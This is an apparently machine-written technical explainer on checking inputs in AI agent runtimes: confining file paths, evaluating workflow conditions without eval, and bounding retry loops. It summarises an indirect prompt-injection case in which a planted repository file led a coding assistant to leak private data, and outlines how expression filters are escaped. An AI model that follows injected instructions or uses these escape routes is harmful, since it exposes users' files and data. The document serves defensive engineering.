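# Input checks in AI agent runtimes: file paths, conditions and loop limits

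## What an agent runtime does and which inputs it must check

An AI agent is a language model together with ordinary software that acts for it. The model produces only text and cannot open a file or send an email itself. A program called the agent runtime reads the text, works out which action it describes, and performs that action. The runtime holds the permissions, so if it opens the wrong file, it exposes that file whatever the user wanted. Three common mistakes have standard names and defences: opening files outside the permitted directory, running conditions as program code, and repeating a loop without end.

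### The agent loop

Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, define an agent by four abilities. It takes in input from its surroundings, plans and executes several steps, calls external tools or runs code, and updates its state according to the results. They trace the usual design to ReAct, an early framework that split a task into cycles of thought, action and observation. One turn of the cycle goes roughly like this:

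1. The runtime sends the model the user's request and a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description in plain language and a schema, which is a formal list of the arguments it accepts and their types.
2. The model replies with an answer or with a tool call, meaning the name of a tool and the argument values the model has written for it.
3. The runtime parses the call and runs the function.
4. The runtime adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole of it back to the model.

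The cycle then repeats until the model writes an answer instead of a call, or until the runtime ends the loop. The schema in step 1 gives limited protection, because requiring a path to be a string doesn't rule out a path to the user's private keys.

Many tools now reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *MCP-38*, a catalogue of threats to MCP by Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), describes the protocol's parts. The host is the application a person uses, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. Inside the host, each client keeps one connection to one MCP server, a program that offers tools. The client gets the list of tools from the server and later sends it the model's calls. The official specification's *Tools* page (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes tools as "model-controlled". An earlier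 edition (Model Context Protocol, 2025) warns that tools "represent arbitrary code execution" and tells developers to treat them with caution.

The warning matters because strangers write much of this code. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 21,097 MCP server listings across nine registries. A server on the user's own machine typically runs as a separate process with all of that user's file permissions. The host may ask the user to approve a call, but as Huang and colleagues point out, approval does not restrict which files the server process can then open. The protocol leaves that restriction to each server or to the host. For input checking, the server is therefore part of the runtime, because it is the last program to handle an argument before the operating system acts on it.

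A workflow builder gives the model less freedom. A person lays out the steps beforehand, often as boxes and arrows on a screen, and the model carries out some of them. Conditions between the steps, such as `total > 1000`, determine which step comes next or whether a loop continues. The builder stores each condition as text, which the runtime must evaluate as true or false.

### Why a model's output is untrusted input

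Input validation means checking data before a program acts on it. The American organisation MITRE maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software flaw. Its entry *CWE-20* describes a product that takes in data without properly checking that the data has the properties needed for safe processing. Those properties depend on the operation. For example, a string that is harmless in the body of an email can be dangerous as a file path.

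There are several reasons to check a model's output, even though developers can easily think of the model as part of their own program and its output as internal data.

The simplest reason to check inputs is that models make mistakes. Even without an attacker, a model may invent a path, misremember its working directory, or repeat a failing call. MITRE's *CWE-1426*, the entry on unvalidated AI output, starts from the fact that nobody can directly control what a generative model produces. It advises developers to run the model in a space without privileges, since its output "cannot be trusted". It adds that developers may rely on input filters and the model's training, "assuming they are more effective than they actually are".

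An outsider can also steer the model through indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content the agent will read, such as a web page, a document or the result of a tool call. The model receives this content as text alongside the user's request, and Shen and colleagues argue that it cannot reliably tell data from commands. They describe a case from early 2025 involving a malicious file in a public repository on the code-hosting site GitHub. A developer's AI assistant read the file and followed its instructions to call a second tool and send out data from private repositories. The attacker did not need access to the developer's machine.

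People also supply text openly. Whoever writes a workflow types its conditions, and may have copied the workflow from someone else. A customer fills in a form, and the runtime places the contents of a field in a prompt or directly in an expression. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security risks, links user input to model output in *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* (2025). Because prompts can control what a model writes, passing that output on unchecked resembles giving users "indirect access to additional functionality".

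A path that the model got wrong can be the same string as a path that an attacker planted, so the runtime cannot distinguish the two. A check therefore has to test the argument itself, regardless of intent.

Shen and colleagues call the steering of agents through text a structurally new class of attack with no direct equivalent in classical software security. MITRE leans the other way, noting in its entry on AI output that many reported prompt-injection vulnerabilities look like typical injection attacks whose input happens to come from a model. It compares them to second-order SQL injection, where a database stores hostile text and a later query executes it. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol Security* (2026) includes both traditional threats that AI amplifies and novel ones.

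The two positions are compatible because they concern different stages. Untrusted text enters through the model's reading of ordinary language, which is new, but it takes effect when the runtime opens a file or evaluates an expression, and the defences at that stage are decades old, as is the stage itself. Those defences also have a practical advantage over any that depend on the model's behaviour. GCVE's *CWE 1427*, a copy of the CWE record on untrusted text in prompts, recommends retesting whenever a developer changes the model or updates its weights, whereas a correct path check works the same way with any model.

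Researchers have nonetheless focused mostly on the model's input. Hossain and colleagues reviewed 85 papers on agent security from 2023 to 2025. About 66% dealt with flaws in how the model takes in text, such as prompt injection and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety training). Only four (4.7%) dealt mainly with flaws that arise when the agent acts, such as tool misuse, code injection and sandbox escapes. The review stops at December 2025, so it misses newer work, including that of Huang and colleagues.

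### A running example

A small company might use an agent to enter suppliers' invoices into its accounts. Invoices arrive by email and are saved in the folder `/srv/invoices`. The agent's `read_file` tool takes a path and returns the file's contents. The folder is the tool's permitted root, meaning the tool should read nothing outside it. A workflow then branches on the condition `total > 1000`. If it holds, the invoice goes to a manager; otherwise, the agent books it. To book an invoice, the model drafts an entry, and a checking program accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the runtime returns the error to the model and requests another draft, repeating this until one passes.

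Suppose the runtime's file tool joins the model's path to the folder name and opens whatever results. A path with enough ".." parts, each meaning "the directory above", leads out of the folder. An absolute path, which starts from the top of the file system, can do the same, because Python's standard path-joining function discards the folder name when an absolute path follows it. MITRE's *CWE-22* covers both under the name path traversal.

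A second weakness, link following (MITRE's *CWE-59*), can occur even when a path contains no unusual characters. For example, the runtime might unpack a supplier's archive into the folder when one of the entries is a symbolic link, which redirects to another place on the disk. Opening that entry then opens the wrong file, even though the path looks right. This is one reason why a correct check involves more than searching a path for "..".

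The quickest way to evaluate a condition such as `total > 1000` is to pass it to `eval`, a function in Python and several other languages that runs a string as program code. The condition can then do anything the language can, including delete files. If the runtime pastes text from the invoice into the expression, the supplier can insert code into the company's program. MITRE's *CWE-94*, code injection, covers programs that build code from outside input without neutralising it. MITRE's *CWE-95*, eval injection, covers the narrower case where that input reaches a call like `eval`. The examples under code injection include agent software. A mathematics component in one framework for language models turned the user's text into a Python expression and executed it, and another framework was open to eval injection through a crafted response from a hosting provider. A runtime can avoid `eval` by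 using an evaluator that accepts only comparisons and a few known names.

If an invoice lacks a tax number and the checking program requires one, no draft can pass unless the model invents the number, so the runtime keeps asking the model for another draft. MITRE's *CWE-835*, infinite loop, describes a loop whose exit condition the program cannot reach. In its first example, which is similar, a program keeps trying to connect to a server and never stops if the server does not respond. The program needs a counter with a maximum number of attempts.

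A loop can do harm even if it eventually ends. If 399 drafts fail before one passes, the company has still paid for the failed drafts. MITRE's broader entry, *CWE-400* (uncontrolled resource consumption), fits that case because it covers any product that fails to control its use of a limited resource.

MITRE has begun to record which of these weaknesses appear in AI products. In April 2026 it added the category *General Software Weaknesses that Appear in Products that Use or Support AI/ML* to the catalogue, and several entries list how prevalent the weakness is in AI technology.

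| Part of the example | Weakness | Prevalence mark for AI | In the 2026 category |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_file` | CWE-22, path traversal | Often prevalent | Yes |
| `read_file` | CWE-59, link following | No mark specific to AI | No |
| Condition | CWE-94, code injection | Undetermined | Yes |
| Condition | CWE-95, eval injection | Often prevalent | Yes |
| Retry loop | CWE-400, uncontrolled resource consumption | Often prevalent | No |
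| Retry loop | CWE-835, infinite loop | No mark specific to AI | No |

The two records differ slightly, since uncontrolled resource consumption has the stronger mark but is missing from the category. The marks come without figures, and MITRE expects to revise the category often, so a "No" in the last column is poor evidence that a weakness is rare.

### One shared cause, two kinds of harm

In each part of the example, untrusted text reaches a powerful operation. A path from the model decides which file opens. A condition that the workflow's author typed, along with anything the runtime pasted into it from an invoice, runs as code. A faulty draft from the model sets off another paid step. Huang and colleagues give an exact version of this for file access. Let *A*(*t*) be the arguments to a tool *t* that an adversary can steer through content the agent reads. Let *E*(*t*, *a*) be the set of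 effects when the tool runs with argument *a*, each effect being a file together with "read" or "write". Everything the adversary can touch is then

Reach(*t*) = ⋃ *E*(*t*, *a*), taken over all *a* in *A*(*t*).

Let *B*(*t*; *d*) be the permissions that the tool's stated purpose justifies in deployment *d*. The tool is faulty when Reach(*t*) ⊄ *B*(*t*; *d*), that is, when at least one steerable argument has an effect outside the justified set. For `read_file`, *B* contains only permission to read files under `/srv/invoices`. The definition also covers conditions if the effects include everything an expression might do. The condition in the example justifies reading one variable, but `eval` permits far more.

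Checking each step separately does not catch a runaway retry loop. The company allows the agent to read the invoice, ask the model for a draft and run the checking program, and each of these steps is still allowed the four-hundredth time. If step *i* costs *c*ᵢ and the company is willing to spend *C* on an invoice, the failure is that *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ exceeds *C*, although no single step looks wrong. A path check can examine one argument at a time, but a loop limit has to keep a count from one step to the next that includes every step that costs something.

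These failures also differ in timing. A single bad path or expression breaks the boundary immediately, and the file is gone by the time anyone reads the log. A runaway loop does its damage gradually, so there is time to intervene if a person or a program is monitoring the total.

Several kinds of evidence help in assessing these failures, and each has limits. Reasoning can show that a check prevents a failure under stated assumptions, or produce a case that gets past it, but it cannot show what developers have built. A vulnerability report shows that a particular version of a product had a flaw, but gives little evidence of how common the flaw is. Scans of published code can count suspicious patterns across thousands of projects, but some of those patterns will be harmless, and MITRE rates automated code analysis as having limited use for finding resource exhaustion. Experiments on running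 agents show whether an attack or a defence works, but only for the models and settings tested.

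## How to keep a file path inside a permitted directory

Every time a program opens a file, the operating system works out where the path leads, using the directories and links on the disk at that moment. Many path checks fail because they examine only the text of the path.

### How a path becomes a file

Linux man-pages' *path_resolution(7)* sets out the procedure for Linux. The kernel, which is the core of the operating system and handles all file access, does roughly this:

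1. It picks a starting directory: normally the top of the file system for an absolute path (one that begins with "/"), and the program's current working directory for a relative one.
2. It splits the path at the slashes and looks up the first component in the starting directory. If it finds a directory, it moves there and looks up the next component.
3. If the component is "..", it moves to the parent directory. The top directory has no parent, so "/.." means the same as "/".
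4. If the component is a symbolic link, it follows the path stored in the link and carries on from wherever that path ends.
5. The last component can be a file, and it may not exist yet, because the program may be about to create it.

The kernel follows at most 40 symbolic links per path and then returns an error, so links that point at each other can't cause an infinite loop.

Steps 3 and 4 can interact in an unexpected way. Suppose `link` is a symbolic link to `/etc`, and a program asks for `link/../a.txt`. A reader would cancel `link` against `..` and expect `a.txt` in the current directory. The kernel instead follows the link to `/etc`, goes up to `/`, and opens `/a.txt`. Python's `normpath` cancels the two components as the reader would, so the *os.path* documentation warns that it may change the meaning of a path that contains symbolic links. Simplifying the text this way produces a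 normalised path. To produce a canonical path, the program has to check the disk to find out where the links go.

### Four requests and three checks

Take an agent whose file tool has the permitted root `/srv/agent/work`. That directory contains a symbolic link named `link`, which points to `/etc`, where Linux keeps its system settings. The model asks for four files:

- `notes/a.txt`, an ordinary file inside the root
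- `../secrets.txt`, which is one level above the root
- `/srv/agent/work-old/key`, an absolute path into a neighbouring directory
- `link/passwd`, which leads to the system's list of user accounts

The tool should open only `notes/a.txt`. The table gives the result of three common checks.

| Request | File it leads to | Filter for ".." | String prefix of the normalised path | Canonical paths, by component |
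|---|---|---|---|---|
| `notes/a.txt` | `/srv/agent/work/notes/a.txt` | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| `../secrets.txt` | `/srv/agent/secrets.txt` | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| `/srv/agent/work-old/key` | `/srv/agent/work-old/key` | Accepts (wrong) | Accepts (wrong) | Rejects |
| `link/passwd` | `/etc/passwd` | Accepts (wrong) | Accepts (wrong) | Rejects |

A filter for ".." blocks only one of the ways out of the directory. It also rejects harmless requests, such as `notes/../b.txt` or a file named `draft..txt`.

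The prefix test joins the request to the root, normalises the result, and checks whether it begins with `/srv/agent/work`. This rejects `../secrets.txt`, but it wrongly accepts `/srv/agent/work-old/key`, which is in a neighbouring directory, because that path begins with the same fifteen characters. Huang and colleagues cite the same error in the reference file server for MCP. Adding a slash to the end of the root before comparing fixes the error, although the developer then has to allow the root directory itself as a special case.

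Python's `commonprefix` function makes this mistake easy because it compares strings one character at a time. For `/usr/lib` and `/usr/local/lib`, it returns `/usr/l`, which isn't a parent directory of either path. Python 3.15 deprecates the function because its name and its place among the path functions make it easy to introduce path traversal by accident. The replacement, `commonpath`, compares whole path components and returns `/usr`.

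No test on the text can catch `link/passwd`, because the text stays inside the root and the link's target is recorded only on disk. Links also need to be resolved before the path is checked. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-67366* (2026) describes an MCP file server that checked each path before resolving its links and then read the file with a function that followed them.

Comparing canonical paths by component classifies all four requests correctly. If the canonical root has components *r*₁, …, *r*ₘ and the canonical request has components *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ, the request is inside the root exactly when *n* ≥ *m* and *p*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ for every *i* up to *m*. Here the root is (srv, agent, work). The request to the neighbouring directory has components (srv, agent, work-old, key), which differ from the root at the third component. The request through the link has components (etc, passwd),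 which differ at the first.

### The standard algorithm

The comparison needs a canonical path, and a file that the agent is about to create doesn't have one yet. The usual solution is to canonicalise the deepest part of the path that exists and then add the missing names back:

```
ROOT = canonical("/srv/agent/work")     # once, at start-up

function permitted(request):
    if request is empty: reject
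    path = request if it is absolute, else ROOT + "/" + request
    missing = []                        # names that do not exist yet

    while nothing exists at path:       # a broken link counts as existing
        name = last component of path   # any error but "not found": reject
        if name is "." or "..": reject
        put name at the front of missing
        remove the last component from path

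    base = canonical(path)              # on any error: reject
    full = base + missing
    if components(full) do not begin with components(ROOT): reject
    return full                         # open this, not the request
```

If the agent tries to write `notes/new/b.txt` and `new` doesn't exist, the loop sets aside `b.txt` and `new`, stops at `notes`, canonicalises it, and adds the two names back. If the agent tries to write `link/new.txt`, the loop stops at `link`, which resolves to `/etc`, so the comparison rejects the request. According to the developer of a file server listed on the MCP registry Glama, servers that resolve only existing files will create the new file outside the root in this case.

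The algorithm doesn't normalise the request at the start, because it would then delete `link/..` from the text and approve a different path from the one the kernel follows.

Python's `exists` function returns false for a broken link, one whose target doesn't exist, while `lexists` returns true. A check that uses `exists` would therefore treat a broken link as an unused file name and allow the write. The write would then follow the link and create the file at its target, which may be outside the root. In the pseudocode, the loop stops at the link, canonicalisation fails, and the tool rejects the request.

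The loop also rejects ".." among the missing names. On Linux, a path such as `new/../../x` can't be resolved while `new` is missing. But some tools create missing directories before they write, and the path then leads outside the root.

Developers should check what their language's canonicalising function does when it can't fully resolve a path. By default, Python's `realpath` resolves as much as it can and appends the rest unchanged, so the result "may still contain links or loops". The Python 3.15 documentation describes two stricter modes. One allows only the last component to be missing. The other also allows missing parent directories, but returns a path with no symbolic links.

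When an operation acts on a link itself, such as deleting it, the tool should canonicalise only the parent directory and leave the final name unresolved. Otherwise, a delete will remove the file that the link points to instead of the link.

### Encodings, letter case, Windows and archives

A check is useful only if the operating system receives the same string that the check examined. Web software often writes a slash as `%2f`. The kernel treats this as three ordinary characters, so it does no harm unless the runtime decodes it after the check. Similarly, Python's file functions don't expand `~` to the user's home directory, but a developer can call a function that does. The runtime therefore has to do all decoding and expansion once, before the check.

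File systems differ in whether they distinguish upper and lower case. On a system that ignores case, `Work` and `work` are the same directory, and an exact comparison may reject a legitimate request, which is inconvenient but safe. On a system that distinguishes case, converting everything to lower case is dangerous because the check will treat a separate directory called `Work` as the permitted `work`. A blocklist rule against `.env` won't match `.ENV` on a system where both names open the same file. It is better to use the spelling the operating system reports, which `realpath` returns on Windows according to Python's 3.15 documentation.

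Windows has many more ways to write a path. `C:foo` means `foo` in the current directory of drive C, and `\foo` starts at the top of the current drive. Older short names such as `PROGRA~1` stand for longer ones, and Windows strips dots and spaces from the end of a name. Some names refer to devices wherever they appear. *Traversal-resistant file APIs* (Neil, 2025) gives the example of a program that tries to create a file named `CONOUT$` and prints to the console instead.

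It is hard to list all of these device names. The Rust library cap-std blocked `COM1` but missed `COM¹`, the version with a superscript digit, which Windows also accepts, according to *CVE-2024-51756* (2024), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE. Python has a function that tests for reserved names, but its documentation calls the result approximate because the rules change between Windows releases.

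Whoever makes an archive, such as a zip or tar file, chooses the paths in it. Neil describes an archive that contains a symbolic link followed by a file whose path goes through that link. A program that checks all the paths before unpacking finds nothing wrong, because the link doesn't exist yet. The program has to check each entry's path as it writes that entry.

Even library code written for this purpose has failed. Python's `tarfile` module has a "data" filter meant to make unpacking safe, but *PSF-2025-9* (2025), an entry in the OSV database of open-source vulnerabilities, reports that the filter allowed writes outside the target directory. The repair was incomplete, and the security company Mondoo describes a later bypass in which the filter approved a symbolic link at one depth and the program recreated it closer to the top. A link to `../x` that stays inside the target directory when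 it is in a subdirectory leads outside when it is recreated at the top level.

### The check-to-use race

A path can pass the full algorithm and still open the wrong file, because checking and opening are separate operations and the disk can change in between:

1. The runtime canonicalises `notes/a.txt`, finds it inside the root, and approves it.
2. Another process renames the `notes` directory and puts a symbolic link called `notes` in its place, pointing outside the root.
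3. The runtime opens the approved path. The kernel resolves it from the beginning, meets the new link, and follows it.

Canonicalising a path doesn't remove the race between checking it and opening the file, because the result is only a string. The path `/srv/agent/work/notes/a.txt` contained no symbolic links when the runtime computed it, but an attacker could replace `notes` with a link before the runtime opens the file. A second check just before opening leaves less time for this but doesn't prevent it.

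Neil describes another version that needs no link. The request `a/b/c/../../../x` normally goes down three directories, up three, and ends at `x` in the root. If another process moves `c` directly into `a` after the kernel has entered `c`, the three upward steps lead to `a`, the root, and then the directory above the root.

How much this matters depends on who else can change the directory. Neil considers validating the path sufficient when attackers have no access to the local file system. A tool that only reads a folder of invoices meets that condition if nobody else can alter the folder while the tool runs. A coding agent usually doesn't meet it, because it may run shell commands, unpack archives and make several tool calls at once in the same directory, and an injected instruction can influence all of these. The runtime for such an agent should assume that the directory can change at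 any time.

### Opening files from a directory handle

The race disappears if the runtime checks each step as part of opening the file. To do that it needs a directory handle, which Unix systems call a file descriptor. A handle refers to the open directory itself, not its name, so it still refers to the original if another process renames the directory or puts something else in its place.

Unix has long had a call, `openat`, that opens a path relative to a handle. By itself it confines nothing. WASI, a system interface for programs compiled to WebAssembly, has design notes explaining that `openat` readily follows ".." and absolute paths. The call has an option to refuse symbolic links, but this applies only to the last component. The notes therefore give a method that goes through the path piece by piece:

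1. Split the path into components and open them one at a time, each from the handle of the directory before it, with the option to refuse links switched on.
2. If a component turns out to be a link, read the path stored in it and put its components at the front of those still to open. If the stored path is absolute, refuse the request.
3. For "..", go back to the directory entered before this one. If there isn't one, refuse the request.

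If another process replaces `notes` with a link just before the runtime opens it, the runtime finds the link and applies rule 2. If the replacement comes just afterwards, the runtime already has the original directory open and continues from there. Moving a directory doesn't help the attacker either, provided the runtime has kept its directory handles, because ".." then returns it to a directory it has already opened.

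Since kernel 5.6, Linux can do all of this in a single call, `openat2`. Linux man-pages' *openat2(2)* says that the option `RESOLVE_BENEATH` makes the call fail if any step of the path resolution leaves the starting directory. It opens `notes/a.txt` and returns an error for the other three requests. If the kernel can't rule out that a ".." escaped because of a race, the call returns a separate error, and the program may try again, up to a fixed number of times as with any retry loop. FreeBSD 13 has an equivalent option.

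`RESOLVE_BENEATH` is stricter than the canonical comparison. It refuses `../work/notes/a.txt`, which leaves the root and comes back, and it refuses every absolute path, including ones that point inside the root. Models may well write absolute paths, so it may help to remove the root from the front of the requested path first. A mistake in this step does little harm, because the kernel still looks for the result inside the root. For example, if careless code removes `/srv/agent/work` from `/srv/agent/work-old/key`, the kernel looks for `-old/key` inside the root and most likely doesn't find it.

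A related option, `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT`, treats the starting directory as the top of the file system. The request `link/passwd` then resolves to `/srv/agent/work/etc/passwd`, and `../secrets.txt` to `/srv/agent/work/secrets.txt`. Both paths stay inside the directory, but a write could end up in an unexpected place. For an agent, `RESOLVE_BENEATH` is probably the better choice, because the model gets an error it can respond to.

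The manual page also lists some limits. A magic link is a link-like object, found mostly in Linux's `/proc` directory, that can refer to things outside a container. `RESOLVE_BENEATH` currently blocks these links, but according to the page this may change, so programs should also set the option that explicitly blocks them. Blocking mount points, where another file system appears as a directory, requires a separate option. The standard C library on most Linux systems, glibc, has no ready-made function for `openat2`, so developers have to make the system call directly or use a library that does.

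Go 1.24 added a portable version called `os.Root`. The program opens a root directory once and then uses the root's functions to read, write and delete files. These functions follow symbolic links that stay inside the directory and return an error for links that lead outside it. They don't guard against mount points, special files in `/proc` or device files, according to the comments in the source code (Go, 2024). Neil explains that the design defends against things an ordinary user can create, such as symbolic links, but not against things that only an administrator can create.

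According to the same comments, the functions for changing a file's permissions, owner and timestamps are vulnerable to a race on Unix. On the `js` platform, where Go programs use the file functions of Node.js, `os.Root` can't guarantee confinement because Node.js lacks the `openat` family of calls. This gap affects many agent tools, since Node.js is one of the two main platforms for MCP servers. Huang and colleagues note that the official TypeScript kit for building these servers has no path-checking helper. A server that relies on Node's standard file functions has to canonicalise the path, compare it with the permitted directory, and then either accept the risk of a race or run inside a sandbox.

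`os.Root` has also had bugs. In March 2026, OSV's *GO-2026-4602* (2026) reported that listing a directory could return details such as size and date for a file outside the root. In April, OSV's *GO-2026-4864* (2026) traced an escape in the permissions function to a Linux call that silently ignores the instruction not to follow links. The most serious bug came in July. According to Go's *Vulnerability Report* (2026), opening `symlink/`, with a trailing slash, followed the link even when it pointed outside the root. On Linux, a trailing slash makes the kernel resolve the name that precedes it, which is easy to forget when writing a resolver by hand. Go has fixed this bug, so developers who use the library get the fix by updating it, while those who wrote their own resolver would first have to discover the problem.

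The Rust library cap-std takes a capability-based approach, in which a function receives a directory object and opens files through it. The object can't be used to open anything outside that directory. The library supports Linux, macOS, FreeBSD and Windows. An early version of its documentation warns that cap-std is not a sandbox for untrusted code, which could simply call the ordinary file functions instead. The library therefore suits a tool that accepts a path from a model, but it can't contain a program that the model has written.

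### What the guarantee rests on

With handle-relative opening, the tool either opens a file beneath the root or returns an error, whatever string the model writes and whatever other processes do to the directory. In the notation introduced earlier, Reach(*t*) contains only files beneath the root. Canonicalising the path and comparing it with the root gives the same result only if nothing changes between the check and the opening. Both methods depend on several further assumptions.

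The model must not choose the root. `os.Root` confines file operations after the program has opened the root, but it follows symbolic links in the root's own name. A member of the Go project wrote in an issue tracker discussion of this behaviour, Go's *os* (2025), that the only safe way is to start from a trusted location. Huang and colleagues found a Git tool that let the caller create a repository anywhere the server could write. Once the caller had turned a directory of private keys into a repository, later calls could read the keys without leaving it, so they would have passed a check against the new root. The operator should set the root in the configuration, where no tool argument can change it.

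Every file operation, including searches and listings, has to go through the check. In *iceener/files-stdio-mcp-server* (2026), Eve, an automated security researcher, tested a small MCP file server. Its read tool correctly refused to follow a link to a file outside the permitted directory, but its search tool returned that file's contents. The search tool checked the directory where the search began, then followed links further down without checking again. Eve found that the reference MCP file server does check each entry. Opening everything through one handle helps prevent this mistake, because the search code then has no other way to reach a file.

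Libraries must not open paths on their own. The Git server that Huang and colleagues studied passed file names to the GitPython library, which read the files without checking that they were inside the repository. A 3D model or word-processing file may also refer to other files by path, and a parser may open those while reading a document that the tool approved. Six of the 150 vulnerable cases that Huang and colleagues confirmed required a specially built document of this kind. When a library accepts data or an open file, the tool should pass that instead of a path, although a parser may still follow references inside the data. If the developer can't prevent that, an operating-system sandbox has to confine the parser to the permitted directory.

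The directory must not contain other routes out, such as mount points or hard links. A hard link gives a file a second name but stores no path for a resolver to follow. If someone creates a hard link inside the directory to a file outside it, every method described here will treat that file as inside.

The path check also does not protect files inside the permitted directory. If the company leaves a password file in `/srv/agent/work`, the agent can read it. If the tool can write there, it can change a script that another program will later run. The safest permitted directory therefore contains only what the task needs.

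## How to evaluate a condition without running arbitrary code

Suppose the company changes its invoice workflow so that the agent may book an entry only when this condition holds:

`score >= 0.8 and status == "approved"`

The checking program gives each draft a `score` between 0 and 1, and the company's approval system supplies the `status`. To evaluate the condition, the runtime has to look up these two values, compare each with a constant and combine the results. Python's `eval` can do this in one line, but it also accepts every other Python expression.

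### What `eval` gives to the author of a condition

A Python expression can't contain a statement such as `import`, but it can call built-in functions that load modules, open files or execute further text. Whoever writes a condition can therefore use the whole language. JavaScript has its own `eval` and a `Function` constructor that builds a function from text.

A developer can keep `eval` and remove the dangerous names, or parse the condition first and refuse anything on a blocklist. Safer options are a small interpreter that accepts only listed operations, or a language designed for conditions, such as the Common Expression Language (CEL). The table shows how each design handles five kinds of text.

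| Text | `eval` without names | Blocklist | Allowlist interpreter | CEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The condition above | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs, with `&&` for `and` |
| A call to Python's `open` | Fails | Rejects, if listed | Rejects | Rejects |
| A route to other code through a value's attributes | Runs | Rejects, if listed | Rejects | Rejects |
| Syntax newer than the filter | Runs | Runs | Rejects | Rejects |
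| `9**9**9` | Runs | Runs, unless listed | Rejects | Rejects |

### Removing names

Python's `eval` accepts a dictionary of the names an expression may use. If the dictionary has no entry for the built-in functions, Python adds them, so the developer has to include an empty entry. An expression that calls `open` then fails because the name is undefined.

A condition can still use objects after the developer removes names from its environment. Every value in Python, including the number 0.8 and the string "approved", has attributes that lead to its class, from there to the class that all others inherit from, and then to every class the program has loaded. Some of those classes can open files or start other programs, and a condition can reach them from a literal without using any of the removed names. JavaScript has a shorter route, because every function links to the constructor that turns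 text into code.

Removing names therefore stops accidents and very simple attacks. It doesn't limit running time or memory either.

### Blocking parts of the syntax tree

A parser turns the example into a tree of seven nodes: `and` at the top, a comparison on each side, and a name and a literal under each comparison. A blocklist filter rejects or rewrites the nodes in such a tree that its developer considers dangerous, such as a call to `eval` or access to certain attributes. The host language then runs what is left. This works better than searching the text because extra spaces and comments don't change the tree.

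A filter that blocks specific constructs is hard to make complete, because a condition can use any construct the filter doesn't block. When a new version of the language adds constructs, the filter permits them before its developer has looked at them.

Cohen and Fogel (2026) measured this gap for one JavaScript filter in *Weird Machine Compositors*. The usual specification of JavaScript syntax trees has 72 node types, and the filter's code for rewriting dangerous names handled 25 of them. The other 47 fell through to a default branch that left the names unchanged. Many of the 47 may be harmless, but a single dangerous one is enough for an escape.

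Filters can also miss old syntax. *Achieving Remote Code Execution on n8n Via Sandbox Escape* (Nehorai, 2026) describes one that overlooked JavaScript's long-discouraged `with` statement. Inside a `with` block, a bare name can refer to a property of an object, but the filter classified the name by its position in the syntax tree and treated it as an ordinary variable.

Upgrading a language can also make an unedited filter unsafe, even if the new version adds no syntax. In Python 3.10, one type of exception gained a reference to the object involved. According to Nehorai, code that catches the exception can use this reference in place of a function that the filter blocks. *Transaction-based Sandboxing for JavaScript* (Keil and Thiemann, 2016) already listed this maintenance problem as a known deficiency of sandboxes that restrict or rewrite JavaScript.

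### Writing an allowlist interpreter

An allowlist interpreter works the other way round. It has a rule for each permitted operation, computes the result itself, and never passes the text to `eval`. If *A* is the set of constructs with a rule, an author can use only *A*, however much the language grows. The example needs very few rules:

```
VARS = {score: a number, status: a string}   # plain values only

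function condition(text):
    if text is longer than 500 characters: reject
    tree = parse(text)                  # parse only; on error: reject
    if tree has more than 100 nodes: reject
    result = value(tree)
    if result is not exactly true or false: reject
    return result

function value(node):
    number, string, true, false:  return it
    name:                         return its value in VARS; if none, reject
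    a and b, a or b, not a:       evaluate every operand;
                                  each must be true or false
    a == b, a != b:               both operands must have the same type
    a < b, a <= b, a > b, a >= b: both operands must be numbers
    anything else:                reject
```

With a score of 0.91 and the status "approved", both comparisons are true, and so is the whole condition. A function call produces a call node, and the interpreter has no rule for call nodes, so it rejects every function call. It rejects attribute access and any future operator for the same reason.

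We can reason about everything this program can do. Each rule returns a number, a string or a truth value. No rule changes anything outside the interpreter or calls a function chosen by the condition's author. The interpreter visits each of the tree's *n* nodes once, so if the longest string has *s* characters, the total work is at most proportional to *n* × *s*. This reasoning assumes that the parser is safe. Very deep nesting can exhaust a parser's memory, so the length check comes first.

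Some details are easy to get wrong. Python parses `0 < score < 0.5` as one comparison node with two operators, so an interpreter that reads only the first operator ignores the upper limit. Python also treats `True` as the number 1, so a loose type check will accept it as a score. In JavaScript, looking up the name `constructor` in an ordinary object returns an inherited function even if the developer never defined a variable with that name. A `Map` avoids this because it returns only entries the developer added.

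### How an allowlist can still lead out

Workflow authors soon ask for more than the list permits. For example, one may want to write `status.lower()` to ignore capital letters. If the developer responds by permitting every attribute and method of every value, a condition can again start from a literal and reach the program's classes.

Blocking suspicious attribute names doesn't prevent all unsafe attribute access. Nehorai points out that Python's string formatting can read attributes named inside a string. These names appear in the syntax tree only as part of a string literal, so a check on attribute nodes misses them.

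A condition can also bypass the interpreter's restrictions through functions the developer lets it call. If it may call `read(path)`, whoever writes the condition can read anything that function can read, so the function needs the same path checks as any other file tool. Similarly, a database connection in `VARS` is harmless while the interpreter has no rule for attributes, but its methods become available as soon as someone adds such a rule.

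Adding operations one at a time is safer. A function `lower(text)` that accepts only a string and returns only a string lets the condition's author lowercase text without exposing the string's other methods. For structured data, the interpreter can look up an exact key in a plain dictionary.

Cohen and Fogel recommend an allowlist but warn that an attacker may still find a dangerous combination of permitted nodes. They list expr-eval, an allowlist evaluator for JavaScript, among the sandboxes that researchers have broken, and they regard process isolation as the minimum security boundary. Their warning applies most to a filter that approves a syntax tree and then has the host language run it, because the host language determines what the approved nodes do. It applies less to the short interpreter above, but each function a developer adds makes it more relevant.

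### Short expressions that cost a lot

An expression can be unable to touch a file and still stop the program. `9**9**9` contains seven characters and five nodes, so it passes any reasonable limit on size. Python works from the right: 9⁹ is 387,420,489, and the result is 9 to that power. The number of digits is

⌊387,420,489 × log₁₀ 9⌋ + 1 = 369,693,100.

Python's integers have no fixed size, so the interpreter will try to compute all 370 million digits, which take up about 150 megabytes. A timer in the same process may not help, because Python doesn't run its signal handlers until the current built-in operation has finished.

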